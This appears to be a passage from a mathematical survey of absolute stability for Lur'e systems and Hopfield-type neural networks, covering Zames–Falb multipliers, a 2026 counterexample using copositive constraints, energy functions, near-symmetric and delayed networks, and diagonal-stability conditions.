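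Kharitenko and Scherer (2022), in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, proved the claim for a larger class of loops. They connected d identical copies of G through one nonlinearity, the vector counterpart of a monotone function, which acts on all d signals together. The test gives the same result for every d, because d stacked copies of the frequency condition are equivalent to one. If the test fails, then for some d a nonlinearity of this kind destabilises the copies or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. The test is therefore exact for the whole family of stacked loops, but Kharitenko and Scherer conjectured that a single loop can be stable when the stacked ones are not.

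### A stable loop without a multiplier

Kharitenko confirmed it in July 2026. Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, returned to an example from the earlier paper,

G(z) = (1.1z + 0.6)/(z² + 1.8z + 0.9),

where φ(y) enters with a plus sign instead of a minus sign. Written out, the loop is

y(i+1) = −1.8y(i) − 0.9y(i−1) + 1.1φ(y(i)) + 0.6φ(y(i−1)).

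For constant gains, the loop is stable up to 37/17, or about 2.176. O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers exist only for slopes up to about 1.8408. Kharitenko's new test certifies stability up to 2.1466, and the loop can be unstable from 2.1471 on.

The instability can easily be checked by hand with φ(y) = (73/34)·max(0, y − 722), whose slopes are 0 and 73/34 ≈ 2.1471. If y takes the values 1980, 722 and −1461 in turn, then φ(1980) = 2701, φ(722) = φ(−1461) = 0, and the equation repeats these three values of y forever.

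The new test uses more general constraints. An O'Shea–Zames–Falb constraint contains only products of an input with an output. Kharitenko also allows products of two inputs and of two outputs, and requires only that the resulting quadratic form be nonnegative for every pair of lists x and w that a monotone function through the origin can produce. One can obtain such products by adding a form that is nonnegative for all x and w, but this gives no information about φ. So the question was whether the general constraints include any that cannot be obtained by adding such a form to an O'Shea–Zames–Falb constraint.

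They do, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supplied the example that proves it, with lists of only two values:

x₁² + x₂² + w₁² + w₂² + 2(¾x₁w₁ + x₂w₁ − 2x₁w₂ + ¾x₂w₂) ≥ 0.

The inequality fails for x = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), where the left-hand side is −2, but no monotone function maps these inputs to these outputs, because the larger input has the smaller output. The inequality holds for all monotone functions. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, we can write x = (a + b, a) and w = (c + d, c) with a, b, c and d nonnegative. The bracket then has only one negative term, −(5/4)bc. The length of x is at least b and that of w is at least √2·c, so this term is at least −|x||w|. The left-hand side is therefore at least (|x| − |w|)², which is nonnegative. Two other orderings need similar arguments, and the remaining three follow by reversing all signs.

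To show that the inequality is new, let B be the matrix with rows (¾, 1) and (−2, ¾), so that the bracket is wᵀBx. Suppose that subtracting 2wᵀMx, for some doubly hyperdominant M, left a form that is nonnegative for all x and w. Then no column of B − M could be longer than 1. The second column is (1 + u, ¾ − δ), where −u and δ are entries of M and u ≥ 0, so u = 0 and δ = ¾. The second row of M has a nonnegative sum, so its lower-left entry lies between −¾ and 0. The corresponding entry of B − M is therefore at most −5/4, which makes the first column longer than 1, a contradiction.

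### Copositive constraints

ChatGPT's example uses only two values and is not tied to a particular loop. To get a stability test, Kharitenko applies such a constraint at every time step to the N most recent values of x and w. Because the constraint holds at each step, its sum over any finite time span is nonnegative, and an LMI can combine this sum with the equations of G.

The difficulty is describing all valid constraints for lists of length N. If the N values of x and the number zero are put in increasing order, the corresponding values of w follow the same order, because φ is monotone and φ(0) = 0. Every value is then a sum of gaps between neighbours, with a minus sign if the value is below zero. The gaps can be any nonnegative numbers, so for each order the constraint must be nonnegative for all nonnegative gaps. A matrix whose quadratic form has this property is called copositive, which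 is a weaker requirement than being nonnegative for all vectors. The N + 1 numbers can be ordered in (N + 1)! ways, and each order gives a matrix that must be copositive.

Checking whether even one matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Kharitenko therefore uses a stricter condition that a solver can handle. Each matrix must be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix, whose quadratic form is never negative, and a matrix with no negative entries. The largest slopes he could certify were as follows.

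| Length of the list, N | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Shea–Zames–Falb constraints | 0.2845 | 0.8035 | 1.7046 | 1.7336 | 1.8315 |
| Copositive constraints | 0.3317 | 1.2304 | 2.0784 | 2.1466 | 2.1466 |
| Orders to cover, (N + 1)! | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |

Lists of four values are enough to disprove the conjecture. For N = 4 and slope 2, well above the 1.8408 at which multipliers cease to exist, Kharitenko gives the proof's matrices as exact fractions, so rounding errors in the solver do not affect the proof. His counterexample is a discrete-time loop and does not settle the corresponding question in continuous time.

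## Energy functions for symmetric networks

The criteria so far guarantee that all trajectories converge to the same equilibrium, so a network that stores several memories cannot satisfy them. Cohen and Grossberg (1983) and Hopfield (1984) proved a weaker property that such a network can have. If the weights are symmetric, so that neuron i acts on neuron j as strongly as j acts on i, every trajectory converges to some equilibrium, which may differ between trajectories. Later papers call this property convergence or complete stability.

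### Hopfield's energy and its derivative

Hopfield had already used an energy function in 1982, for neurons with only two states. Each neuron updates at random times, turning on if its total input is positive and off if it is negative. With outputs v and zero thresholds, the energy is −½vᵀWv − uᵀv. When neuron i changes its output by Δvᵢ, the energy changes by −Δvᵢ times the neuron's total input. This change is never positive, because the neuron switches in the direction of its input. The network has finitely many states, so the switching eventually stops.

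The 1984 network x' = −x + Wg(x) + u has continuous outputs v = g(x), and its energy has one more term:

E = −½vᵀWv − uᵀv + Σᵢ ∫₀^{vᵢ} gᵢ⁻¹(s) ds.

The inverse function gᵢ⁻¹ recovers a neuron's input from its output. (The paper prints a plus sign before the input term uᵀv, but the derivative that follows needs a minus.)

To differentiate E, start with its slope in the direction of one output vᵢ. The quadratic term contributes −½Σⱼ(wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)vⱼ, which equals −Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ if W is symmetric. The integral contributes xᵢ. Together,

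∂E/∂vᵢ = −(Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ + uᵢ − xᵢ) = −xᵢ'.

The chain rule then gives

E' = −Σᵢ xᵢ'vᵢ' = −Σᵢ gᵢ'(xᵢ)(xᵢ')².

If the activations are increasing, no term in this sum is negative, so E never rises. If the slopes gᵢ' are strictly positive, E stays constant only when every xᵢ' is zero. Without symmetry, E' also contains the term ½v'ᵀ(W − Wᵀ)v, which can have either sign.

Each output changes in the direction that lowers the energy, at a rate that depends on the slope of its own activation function, vᵢ' = −gᵢ'(xᵢ)·∂E/∂vᵢ. The trajectories therefore do not follow the steepest descent, and in Hopfield's contour map of a two-neuron network they cross the energy contours at oblique angles.

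### The Cohen–Grossberg model

Cohen and Grossberg studied a wider class of systems,

xᵢ' = aᵢ(xᵢ)[bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σₖ cᵢₖdₖ(xₖ)],

with positive aᵢ, nondecreasing dₖ and symmetric, nonnegative cᵢₖ. The class includes the Volterra–Lotka equations for competing species and a model of the evolution of large molecules, as well as neural networks in which the strength of an input depends on the neuron's current activity. Their function is

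V = −Σᵢ ∫₀^{xᵢ} bᵢ(s)dᵢ'(s) ds + ½Σⱼₖ cⱼₖdⱼ(xⱼ)dₖ(xₖ),

and its derivative is −Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ'[bᵢ − Σₖ cᵢₖdₖ]².

As Zhang and colleagues note, the Hopfield network has this form. Setting aᵢ = 1, bᵢ = uᵢ − xᵢ, cᵢₖ = −wᵢₖ and dₖ = gₖ turns V into Hopfield's energy, up to a constant. However, the 1983 theorem does not cover every Hopfield network, because it requires nonnegative cᵢₖ, which means that neurons can only inhibit one another through these connections. This condition serves to keep the states bounded, which a bounded activation such as tanh does anyway, and the calculation of V' does not depend on it.

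The version with dᵢ' contains no inverse function, so it also works for activations with flat sections. Cohen and Grossberg needed this for neurons that send no signal below a threshold.

They called their result absolute stability, but the term means something different in control theory. They wanted every trajectory to converge for every choice of the network's parameters, because learning slowly changes the weights and should not destroy the network's ability to hold a pattern. Forti and Tesi (2004), in *Absolute stability of analytic neural networks*, use the term similarly, for convergence that holds for all parameters and nonlinearities in specified sets. Neither definition requires a unique equilibrium.

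### From falling energy to convergence

E can be negative and is stationary at every equilibrium, so Lyapunov's theorem does not apply to it directly. LaSalle's invariance principle, which completed the Popov proof for the running example, applies instead.

With tanh activations, each |xᵢ| eventually falls to about Σⱼ|wᵢⱼ| + |uᵢ| or less, so the trajectory stays bounded. By LaSalle's principle, it approaches a set of trajectories along which E' stays zero, and the formula for E' shows that these trajectories are equilibria.

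The bound on the activations is essential. With g(x) = x and cross-weights of 2 between two neurons, the energy always decreases, but the state grows like e^t along the direction (1, 1) and E tends to minus infinity.

A trajectory could still, in principle, drift along a continuous line of equilibria without ever settling. Danciu and Răsvan (2000), in *On Popov-type stability criteria for neural networks*, point out that LaSalle's invariance principle alone does not rule this out. The points to which a trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily closely form a connected set of equilibria. If the equilibria are isolated, this set contains only one of them, and the trajectory converges to it.

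Cohen and Grossberg faced a harder version of this problem because the state of a neuron below its threshold can change without changing V. They used Sard's theorem to show that, for almost all weights, the neurons above threshold have at most countably many possible resting patterns, so these neurons settle. Each neuron below threshold then receives an almost constant input, and its state follows an equation in one variable, whose solutions cannot oscillate.

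Twenty years later, Di Marco, Forti and Tesi (2003), in *On absolute stability of convergence*, removed the "almost all" qualification for additive networks, such as Hopfield's, with sigmoidal and piecewise analytic activations (made of pieces that have convergent power series). They showed that every trajectory has finite length and therefore converges to a single point, even if the equilibria form a continuum.

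### Comparison with the Lur'e–Postnikov function

Hopfield's energy contains integrals of inverse activations, whereas a Lur'e–Postnikov function adds integrals of the nonlinearities themselves to a quadratic form. The two kinds of integral are closely related. If g(0) = 0, the area under g from 0 to x and the area under g⁻¹ from 0 to g(x) together fill a rectangle with sides x and g(x). Hence

E = −½g(x)ᵀWg(x) − uᵀg(x) + xᵀg(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀^{xᵢ} gᵢ(s) ds,

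which is the form that Betteti and Bullo (2025), in *Contraction and Concentration of Measures with Applications to Theoretical Neuroscience*, use for a network without the separate input u.

The integrals now look like those of Lur'e and Postnikov, but with a minus sign, and the quadratic term contains the outputs g(x) instead of the state x. A Lur'e–Postnikov function must be positive away from the equilibrium, so that its decrease forces the state towards that point. E need not be positive, so it can have several minima. In both cases, one formula works for a whole class of nonlinearities. Hopfield's proof requires gᵢ only to be bounded and increasing.

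The reference lists suggest that the neural-network researchers arrived at their functions without control theory. Cohen and Grossberg cite LaSalle for the invariance principle and ecologists for earlier Lyapunov functions for models of competing species. Hopfield extended the energy function from his own two-state model and cites stability theorems from chemistry, circuits and biology. Neither Hopfield nor Cohen and Grossberg cite Lur'e, Postnikov or Popov, and Hopfield does not cite Cohen and Grossberg.

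### Two neurons with three equilibria

Take two tanh neurons with cross-weights of 2, no self-connections and no input:

x₁' = −x₁ + 2tanh(x₂), x₂' = −x₂ + 2tanh(x₁).

At an equilibrium, x₁ = 2tanh(x₂) and x₂ = 2tanh(x₁). If x₁ were larger than x₂, the equations would make tanh(x₂) larger than tanh(x₁), which is impossible because tanh is increasing. Likewise, x₂ cannot be larger than x₁. So x₁ = x₂, and each neuron satisfies the same equation as the single neuron with w = 2. The equilibria are therefore the origin and ±(1.915, 1.915).

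Because the weights are symmetric, the energy E falls along every trajectory, and each trajectory converges to an equilibrium. E is 0 at the origin and about −0.653 at the other two equilibria. Near the origin, E is approximately −v² along v₁ = v₂ = v and 3v² along v₁ = −v₂ = v. The origin is therefore a saddle, since E falls away from it in the first direction and rises in the second.

The network is nevertheless not absolutely stable in the sector [0, 1], because its trajectories converge to different points. Replacing tanh(x) with kx gives a linear network that stops converging to the origin once k reaches 1/2, so absolute stability is lost there. For k < 1/2, V = x₁² + x₂² is a Lyapunov function for every pair of activations in the sector [0, k].

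An optimisation circuit therefore needs to be below such a limit and a memory above it. According to Danciu and Răsvan's summary, Noldus and his colleagues treat each equilibrium of a classification network as the prototype of a class, which consists of all the initial states that converge to that equilibrium.

Hopfield showed that changing the steepness of the activations moves a network between these two regimes. If the neurons have no self-connections or external inputs and their outputs lie between −1 and 1, very steep activations put the energy minima at corners of the cube of possible outputs, where they coincide with the stable states of the two-state model. As the activations become flatter, the minima move inward and disappear one by one until only zero remains. In the example, tanh(βx) gives three equilibria for β > 1/2 and one for smaller β.

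### Which equilibrium the network reaches

The energy tells us only that a trajectory ends no higher than it started. From x = (3, −2) in the two-neuron network, E starts at about 3.2, which is above the energy of all three equilibria and so rules none of them out. For this network the sum S = x₁ + x₂ gives the answer. It obeys

S' = −S + 2(tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂)),

where the bracket has the same sign as S, so S never changes sign. Trajectories with S > 0 go to (1.915, 1.915), those with S < 0 go to the opposite equilibrium, and only those that start exactly on S = 0 end at the origin. The start (3, −2) therefore leads to the positive equilibrium. Most networks have no such convenient quantity.

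Noise can carry the state from one energy minimum to another. Betteti and Bullo simulated a noisy network of two tanh neurons whose energy has minima near ±(1, 1) and deeper ones near ±(3, −3). After a long time, most of the probability lay around the deeper pair. They also proved a theorem to this effect, but it relies on an assumption about the long-run distribution itself, which they could check only numerically.

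### Slightly asymmetric weights

No manufacturer can make two resistors exactly equal, so the theorem's usefulness depends on how nearly symmetric networks behave. Hopfield thought approximate symmetry would be enough in practice, and mentioned unpublished simulations in which John Platt had removed random connections from a symmetric network.

Cohen and Grossberg had already given a counterexample within their own class of equations, a model of three competing species by May and Leonard:

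x₁' = x₁(1 − x₁ − αx₂ − βx₃),

with the other two equations obtained by rotating the indices. If β > 1 > α and α + β > 2, almost all trajectories with positive populations oscillate forever. The values α = 0.99 and β = 1.02 satisfy these conditions, although the matrix of coefficients is then almost symmetric.

The same thing can happen in a network of two tanh neurons. Let W have the rows (1 + ε, −ε) and (ε, 1 + ε) for a small positive ε, and write t₁ and t₂ for the outputs. An equilibrium must satisfy

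x₁ − t₁ = ε(t₁ − t₂), x₂ − t₂ = ε(t₁ + t₂).

The difference x − tanh(x) has the sign of x and increases with x. If both outputs are positive, the first equation requires t₁ > t₂, but the second has the larger right-hand side, which requires t₂ > t₁. The other combinations of signs lead to similar contradictions, so the origin is the only equilibrium. The linearization there has eigenvalues ε ± jε, so nearby trajectories spiral outwards. Because the state is bounded and cannot converge to an equilibrium, it must approach a periodic oscillation, by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem for systems in the plane. This happens for every ε > 0, whereas at ε = 0 both neurons settle to zero.

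The oscillation in the example can start so easily because two eigenvalues at the equilibrium are already zero when ε = 0. In a network with symmetric W and increasing activations, the eigenvalues at an equilibrium are always real. An oscillation grows out of an equilibrium through a Hopf bifurcation, in which a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis. An arbitrarily small asymmetry can cause this only if two of the real eigenvalues are already at or very near zero. Hopfield's view may therefore be sound for a memory whose equilibria have eigenvalues far from zero.

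Di Marco, Forti and Tesi (2002), in *Existence and characterization of limit cycles in nearly symmetric neural networks*, showed that convergence is not robust in general. The size of the resulting oscillations can be very sensitive to errors in the electronic connections, depending on the activation, the weights and the number of neurons. In *Bifurcations of neural networks with almost symmetric interconnection matrices* (2002), they found three-neuron networks arbitrarily close to symmetry that fail to converge. In simulations, some of these networks went through repeated period doublings and reached more complicated motion.

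### Delays

The energy argument also assumes that neurons respond instantly. Hopfield required delays to be considerably shorter than the time constant of the circuit. In *Dynamics of Analog Neural Networks with Time Delay*, Marcus and Westervelt used analysis, simulation and experiments on a small electronic network to test how short the delays need to be. They replaced g(x(t)) by g(x(t − τ)) and measured the delay τ in units of the time constant.

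If g has slope 1 at zero and λ is an eigenvalue of W, small deviations from the origin along the corresponding eigenvector grow or decay at a rate s that satisfies

s + 1 = λe^(−sτ).

Without delay, s = λ − 1, so a negative λ only makes the decay faster. With a delay, the feedback arrives late and a negative λ can cause a growing oscillation. Marcus and Westervelt's criterion is that no sustained oscillation occurs if

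τ < π/(2|λ_min|),

where λ_min is the most negative eigenvalue. They derived it from the behaviour near the origin, so it is not a proof for all initial states, but it agreed with their simulations and experiments.

For steep activations this criterion is too strict, because the permitted delay shrinks to zero. They therefore analysed the case in which all the neurons swing with equal amplitude, and found that the oscillation disappears below

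τ = −ln(1 + λ_max/λ_min).

In a network of N neurons that all inhibit one another equally, this limit is ln((N − 1)/(N − 2)). It falls from 0.69 for three neurons to about 0.01 for a hundred, so a delay of just over one percent of the time constant allows the larger network to oscillate. At high gain, a ring with connections of equal strength oscillates only if it has an odd number of neurons and an odd number of inhibitory connections. The critical delay for such a ring instead rises with size, from 0.69 for three neurons to about 3.2 for eleven.

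The two-neuron network with cross-weights of 2 has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the criterion gives τ < 0.79. The origin starts to lose stability along the line x₁ = −x₂ at exactly τ = 2π/(3√3), or about 1.21. Even beyond this delay, initial states off that line probably still settle. Marcus and Westervelt found no sustained oscillation for delays up to about 10 in any symmetric network they examined whose largest eigenvalue was positive and at least as large in magnitude as its most negative one.

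### Frequency conditions for several equilibria

Control theorists had developed their own theory of systems with many equilibria. Moser began it with a paper in 1967, and the school of Yakubovich and Leonov continued it. In 1994 Noldus, Vingerhoeds and Loccufier applied this approach to neural networks, and Danciu and Răsvan extended their result.

The method differentiates the loop equation. With z = x', the loop x' = Ax − Bφ(y) − h, where h is a constant, becomes

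z' = Az − BDCz, y' = Cz,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes φᵢ'(yᵢ). Every equilibrium of the original loop corresponds to z = 0, wherever it lies. The nonlinearities now appear only through their slopes, which the slope restriction bounds between 0 and kᵢ.

The frequency condition resembles Popov's, but the multiplier 1 + q/(jω) replaces 1 + jωq. An engineer would call it a proportional-integral multiplier, whereas Popov's is proportional-derivative. With diagonal matrices Θ ≥ 0, Q and K, the last of which contains the slope bounds, the matrix

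ΘK⁻¹ + (Θ + Q/(jω))C(jωI − A)⁻¹B

must have a Hermitian part without negative eigenvalues at every ω. The condition also requires QW to be symmetric in the case of the Hopfield network. If it holds, every bounded trajectory approaches the set of equilibria, a property called dichotomy. Dichotomy alone allows some trajectories to escape to infinity, but bounded activations exclude this when the linear part is stable.

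For the Hopfield network, A = −I, B = −W and C = I. Choosing Θ = Q = I makes the factors 1 + jω cancel, which leaves

K⁻¹ + jW/ω.

The Hermitian part is K⁻¹ + j(W − Wᵀ)/(2ω). If W is symmetric, the second term is zero and the condition holds for any slope bound. Otherwise, the second term grows without limit as ω approaches zero and the condition fails. Other choices of Q allow an asymmetric W only if multiplying its rows by suitable constants makes it symmetric, as happens when neurons with symmetric connections have different capacitances.

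The method even leads back to Hopfield's energy. When W is invertible, one solution of the lemma's equations is P = −½W⁻¹. The Lyapunov function that results, measured from an equilibrium x*, is

−½x'ᵀW⁻¹x' + ½(x − x*)ᵀW⁻¹(x − x*) − Σᵢ ∫_{xᵢ*}^{xᵢ} (gᵢ(s) − gᵢ(xᵢ*)) ds.

(Danciu and Răsvan's final formula has the opposite sign in the middle term, but their derivation gives the sign used here.) Substituting g(x) = W⁻¹(x' + x − u) into Hopfield's energy gives the same function, up to a constant.

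The frequency method recovers the known result for Hopfield networks but keeps its main restriction, symmetry. Danciu and Răsvan improved on the test of Noldus and his colleagues by using a lower bound on the slopes as well as an upper one, but the lower bound is zero for the usual sigmoids, so the two tests coincide. They suggested that criteria for monotone nonlinearities, such as those of Yakubovich, Brockett and Willems, might relax the symmetry requirement.

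A more recent alternative is k-contraction. *Lurie networks with robust convergent dynamics* lists it among the methods for Lur'e systems that can establish convergence to points, lines or planes. For k = 2, the dynamics must shrink areas. This excludes periodic oscillations in the plane, because the area inside a closed trajectory would stay constant. Two neurons without self-connections shrink every area at the rate 2, whatever their cross-weights and activations. Changing one of the cross-weights in the example from 2 to 1.9 or −2 therefore cannot cause periodic oscillations, although the energy argument no longer applies.

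## Absolute stability of Hopfield networks and diagonal stability

Symmetric weights guarantee only that a Hopfield network settles at some equilibrium, but an optimisation circuit must settle at the right one. Its designer chooses W and u so that −½vᵀWv − uᵀv, the part of the energy that depends on the connections, equals the function to be minimised. Engineers call the result a spurious response if the circuit settles at a poor equilibrium.

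The two tanh neurons with cross-weights of 2 can give such a response when each receives a small input of 0.1. One stable equilibrium is at about (2.03, 2.03), with energy −0.85, and another is at about (−1.79, −1.79), with energy −0.46. From the starting state (−1, −1), the network goes to the second, although the first has lower energy. The previous problem may have left the circuit in such a state, so the operator would have to reset it before each new input. Steil and Ritter, in *Maximisation of stability ranges for recurrent neural networks subject to on-line adaptation*, credit Hirsch with observing that a single globally stable equilibrium makes the reset unnecessary.

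The designer also does not know the amplifiers' exact response curves, and the inputs change with every problem. Forti, Liberatore and colleagues (1994), in *On absolute stability of neural networks*, therefore call a network absolutely stable if, for every activation function and every constant input, it has a unique equilibrium that attracts all trajectories. The activation functions in this early work were bounded and smooth, with a positive slope that had no upper limit.

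### Tests on the size of the weights

The simplest tests require small weights. Suppose that the activations have slopes in [0, 1], and measure the state from an equilibrium x*, so that z = x − x* and h(z) = g(z + x*) − g(x*). Then z' = −z + Wh(z), and |h(z)| ≤ |z|. With V = ½|z|²,

V' = −|z|² + zᵀWh(z) ≤ −(1 − ‖W‖)|z|²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If ‖W‖ < 1, the network settles.

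Researchers were using conditions of this kind by 1990, and in 1992 Matsuoka published stability conditions for asymmetric weights. Steil and Ritter attribute a version for neurons with different leak rates to Wang and Michel, and call it very conservative. The norm ignores the sign of the feedback, so a single neuron with w = −5 fails the test even though its feedback only makes it settle faster. The test is also stricter for steeper activations. With slopes up to k it requires ‖W‖ < 1/k, so only W = 0 passes if the slope has no limit.

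### Symmetric weights and activations of any slope

Forti, Manetti and Marini (1994), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for absolute stability of neural networks*, proved that a network with symmetric weights is absolutely stable if and only if W is negative semidefinite, meaning that W has no positive eigenvalue. Their proof was rather complex, and Liang and Wu (1998), in *A simple proof of a necessary and sufficient condition for absolute stability*, gave a simpler one using only the known convergence of symmetric networks and basic algebra of symmetric matrices. The following argument uses the same tools.

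To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that W has an eigenvalue λ > 0. Set u = 0 and g(x) = tanh(βx). The origin is then an equilibrium with energy 0. For a small output vector v along the eigenvector of λ, the energy is approximately

E ≈ −½(λ − 1/β)|v|²,

which is negative if the activation is steep enough, with β > 1/λ. A trajectory that starts there can never return to the origin, because its energy does not rise. But every trajectory of a symmetric network approaches equilibria, so the network must have at least one other equilibrium.

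For sufficiency, suppose that W is negative semidefinite and that x and x̄ are two equilibria. Subtracting their equations gives

x − x̄ = WΔg, with Δg = g(x) − g(x̄).

If x and x̄ are distinct equilibria, then x − x̄ = WΔg, where Δg is the difference between their activation vectors. Multiplying both sides on the left by Δgᵀ turns the left-hand side into Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)Δgᵢ, which is positive because each activation is increasing. The right-hand side becomes ΔgᵀWΔg, which is at most zero, so there cannot be two equilibria. Bounded activations guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and all trajectories converge to it.

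Forti and colleagues concluded that these are the only circuits of this type that can solve optimisation problems without a risk of spurious responses. The objective function −½vᵀWv − uᵀv is convex in v exactly when W is negative semidefinite, so the circuit avoids this risk for every activation only if the problem is convex.

This condition excludes every symmetric Hopfield network without self-connections, except one with no connections at all. The diagonal of W is zero in such a network, so the eigenvalues add up to zero and at least one must be positive. The condition is weaker when no activation function has a slope above k. A symmetric network is then absolutely stable as long as the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1/k.

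### Weighting the neurons

The uniqueness proof never used the symmetry of W. It needs only ΔgᵀWΔg ≤ 0, and it still works if each neuron's equation first gets its own positive weight dᵢ. With D the diagonal matrix of these weights, the condition becomes

DW + WᵀD ≤ 0,

where "≤ 0" means negative semidefinite. A matrix W with this property for some positive diagonal D is Lyapunov diagonally semistable. If the inequality is strict, W is Lyapunov diagonally stable.

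Kaszkurewicz and Bhaya (1995), in *Comments on "Necessary and sufficient condition for absolute stability of neural networks"*, pointed out that a Lyapunov function from their earlier work on neural circuits easily proves a stronger version of the sufficient half of the 1994 theorem. Their version requires only diagonal semistability, so it also covers asymmetric weights. They also discussed which matrices satisfy a necessary and sufficient condition, and made a conjecture about it.

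Diagonal semistability is not necessary once W may be asymmetric. Let neuron 2 act on neuron 1 with weight 1, with no other connections:

x₁' = −x₁ + g(x₂) + u₁, x₂' = −x₂ + u₂.

For any activation g, neuron 2 settles at u₂ and neuron 1 then settles at g(u₂) + u₁. But DW + WᵀD has zeros on the diagonal and d₁ in both off-diagonal entries, so it always has a positive eigenvalue.

Exact conditions for absolute stability are known for some asymmetric weight matrices. If W is normal (it commutes with its transpose), the network is absolutely stable exactly when no eigenvalue of W has a positive real part. *New necessary and sufficient conditions for absolute stability of neural networks* (2007) generalises the symmetric and normal cases using a Lie algebra condition, and gives simple procedures for generating more absolutely stable networks from normal weight matrices.

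### The theorem of Forti and Tesi

Manufacturing errors are not the only source of asymmetric weights. As Zhang and colleagues note, circuits for linear and quadratic programming are asymmetric by design. Forti and Tesi (1995), in *New conditions for global stability of neural networks*, covered both cases. If the slopes of the activations lie in [0, 1], their condition is that W − I is Lyapunov diagonally stable:

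D(W − I) + (W − I)ᵀD < 0 for some positive diagonal D.

This is an LMI with only n unknowns, the entries of D. If the slope limits kᵢ differ between neurons, the diagonal matrix with entries 1/kᵢ replaces I. If the slopes are unbounded, this matrix becomes zero, and the theorem requires W itself to be diagonally semistable.

Forti and Tesi first proved that the map x ↦ x − Wg(x) takes every value exactly once, so that each input u has exactly one equilibrium. This also covers unbounded activations such as ReLU. To prove convergence, they used a function of the Lur'e–Postnikov type,

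V = ½|z|² + c·Σᵢ dᵢ ∫₀^{zᵢ} hᵢ(s) ds,

with a constant c > 0 still to be chosen. Along a trajectory,

V' = −|z|² + zᵀWh − c·hᵀDz + c·hᵀDWh.

Since each hᵢ has slopes in [0, 1], zᵢhᵢ ≥ hᵢ², and the last two terms add up to at most c·hᵀD(W − I)h. By diagonal stability this is at most −cμ|h|² for some μ > 0. The term zᵀWh can have either sign, but it is never larger than ½|z|² + ½‖W‖²|h|². Together,

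V' ≤ −½|z|² − (cμ − ½‖W‖²)|h|².

If c ≥ ‖W‖²/(2μ), then V' ≤ −½|z|². The i-th integral in V is at most zᵢ²/2, so V is at most a constant multiple of |z|² and the state converges exponentially.

If the activation slopes are unbounded, we can no longer use the inequality zᵢhᵢ ≥ hᵢ². Let U = Σᵢ dᵢ∫hᵢ be the sum of the integrals. Semistability gives U' ≤ −hᵀDz ≤ 0, so U never rises above its starting value. Because hᵢ is nondecreasing, its integral grows without limit once hᵢ has left zero, so zᵢ must stay in a bounded range whenever hᵢ is nonzero. If the slopes are bounded on every bounded range, let ρ be a bound on this one. Then zᵢhᵢ ≥ hᵢ²/ρ there, and the rest of the proof works as before, except that the constant c now depends on the starting state.

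The original theorem also assumed that every activation is zero at zero, which excludes the logistic sigmoid. This assumption is unnecessary because replacing g by g − g(0) and adding Wg(0) to the input leaves the equation unchanged. The theorem further assumed that activations with unlimited slopes are strictly increasing, which excludes functions with flat sections, but the argument with U doesn't need this assumption. *Absolute exponential stability of neural networks with asymmetric connection matrices* (1997) adds that convergence is exponential for asymmetric weights too, at a rate inversely proportional to the network's time constant.

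The programming circuits show why diagonal semistability suits asymmetric designs. Suppose that the problem is to minimise ½vᵀQv + aᵀv subject to Rv ≥ e, where Q has no negative eigenvalue. In a simple circuit for it, one group of neurons represents the variables v. A second group measures how far each constraint falls short, e − Rv, and pushes the variables back through the weights Rᵀ. The weight matrix is

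```
W  =  [ −Q    Rᵀ ]
      [ −R    0  ]
```

With D = I, the blocks R and Rᵀ cancel in W + Wᵀ, which leaves −2Q and 0 on the diagonal. So W is diagonally semistable for every R, and the constraints cannot destabilise the circuit however strongly they act. In practice the amplifiers that enforce the constraints respond with a lag. Forti and Tesi considered their main result for this application to be that the circuits remain globally stable when the analysis includes this lag.

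### Two networks that fail the norm test

Let two neurons have no self-connections and slopes in [0, 1]:

x₁' = −x₁ + a·g₁(x₂), x₂' = −x₂ + b·g₂(x₁).

(Here g₁ and g₂ are the activations of neurons 2 and 1, in the order of the equations.) The matrix D(W − I) + (W − I)ᵀD has −2d₁ and −2d₂ on the diagonal and ad₁ + bd₂ in both other places, so it is negative definite when

4d₁d₂ > (ad₁ + bd₂)².

If a = 10 and b = −10, choosing d₁ = d₂ = 1 makes the right-hand side zero, so the network satisfies the condition even though ‖W‖ = 10. Neuron 2 excites neuron 1, which inhibits neuron 2, so a disturbance circulates between them without growing. Because W + Wᵀ = 0, the network is also stable for activations of any slope.

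When a = 4 and b = 0.2, ‖W‖ = 4. Equal weights fail because 4.2² = 17.64 is more than 4. But with d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 20, the left-hand side is 80 and the right-hand side is 64, so the network passes. In general, if a and b have the same sign, the best weights make ad₁ equal to bd₂, and the condition reduces to ab < 1, which holds here because ab = 0.8. No stable network of this type fails the test, because with g(x) = x the eigenvalues are −1 ± √(ab) and the network stops settling at ab = 1.

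The norm test fails on these two networks for different reasons. For the weights 4 and 0.2, it fails only because of the units used to measure the two states. Rescaling the states can make both weights √0.8, about 0.89, and the network then passes the test. The network with weights 10 and −10 fails in any units, since at least one of its weights always has a magnitude of 10 or more.

The network with weights 10 and −10 also shows why V needs the integrals. A purely quadratic V that proved stability would also prove it for slopes that change with time. But if the state starts at z = (0, 1), and neuron 1 has slope 0 and neuron 2 has slope 1 for one unit of time, the state moves to about (3.68, 0.37). Exchanging the slopes for another unit of time takes it to about (1.35, −13.4). Repeating this cycle makes the state grow without limit, so no purely quadratic V can prove this network stable.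 For the same reason, Gokhale and colleagues find that diagonal stability of W − I is necessary but not sufficient for their stricter requirement that all trajectories converge toward one another in one fixed norm.

A ring of three neurons, one of whose connections is inhibitory, is a neural version of the third-order running example:

x₁' = −x₁ − a·g(x₃), x₂' = −x₂ + a·g(x₁), x₃' = −x₃ + a·g(x₂).

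The largest eigenvalue of (W + Wᵀ)/2 is a/2, so W − I is diagonally stable with D = I for a < 2. The linear network begins to oscillate at a = 2, so this test is exact as well. The total gain around the ring is then a³ = 8, the limit Popov's criterion gave for G(s) = 1/(s + 1)³. The norm test guarantees stability only for a < 1, like the small-gain test without centring.

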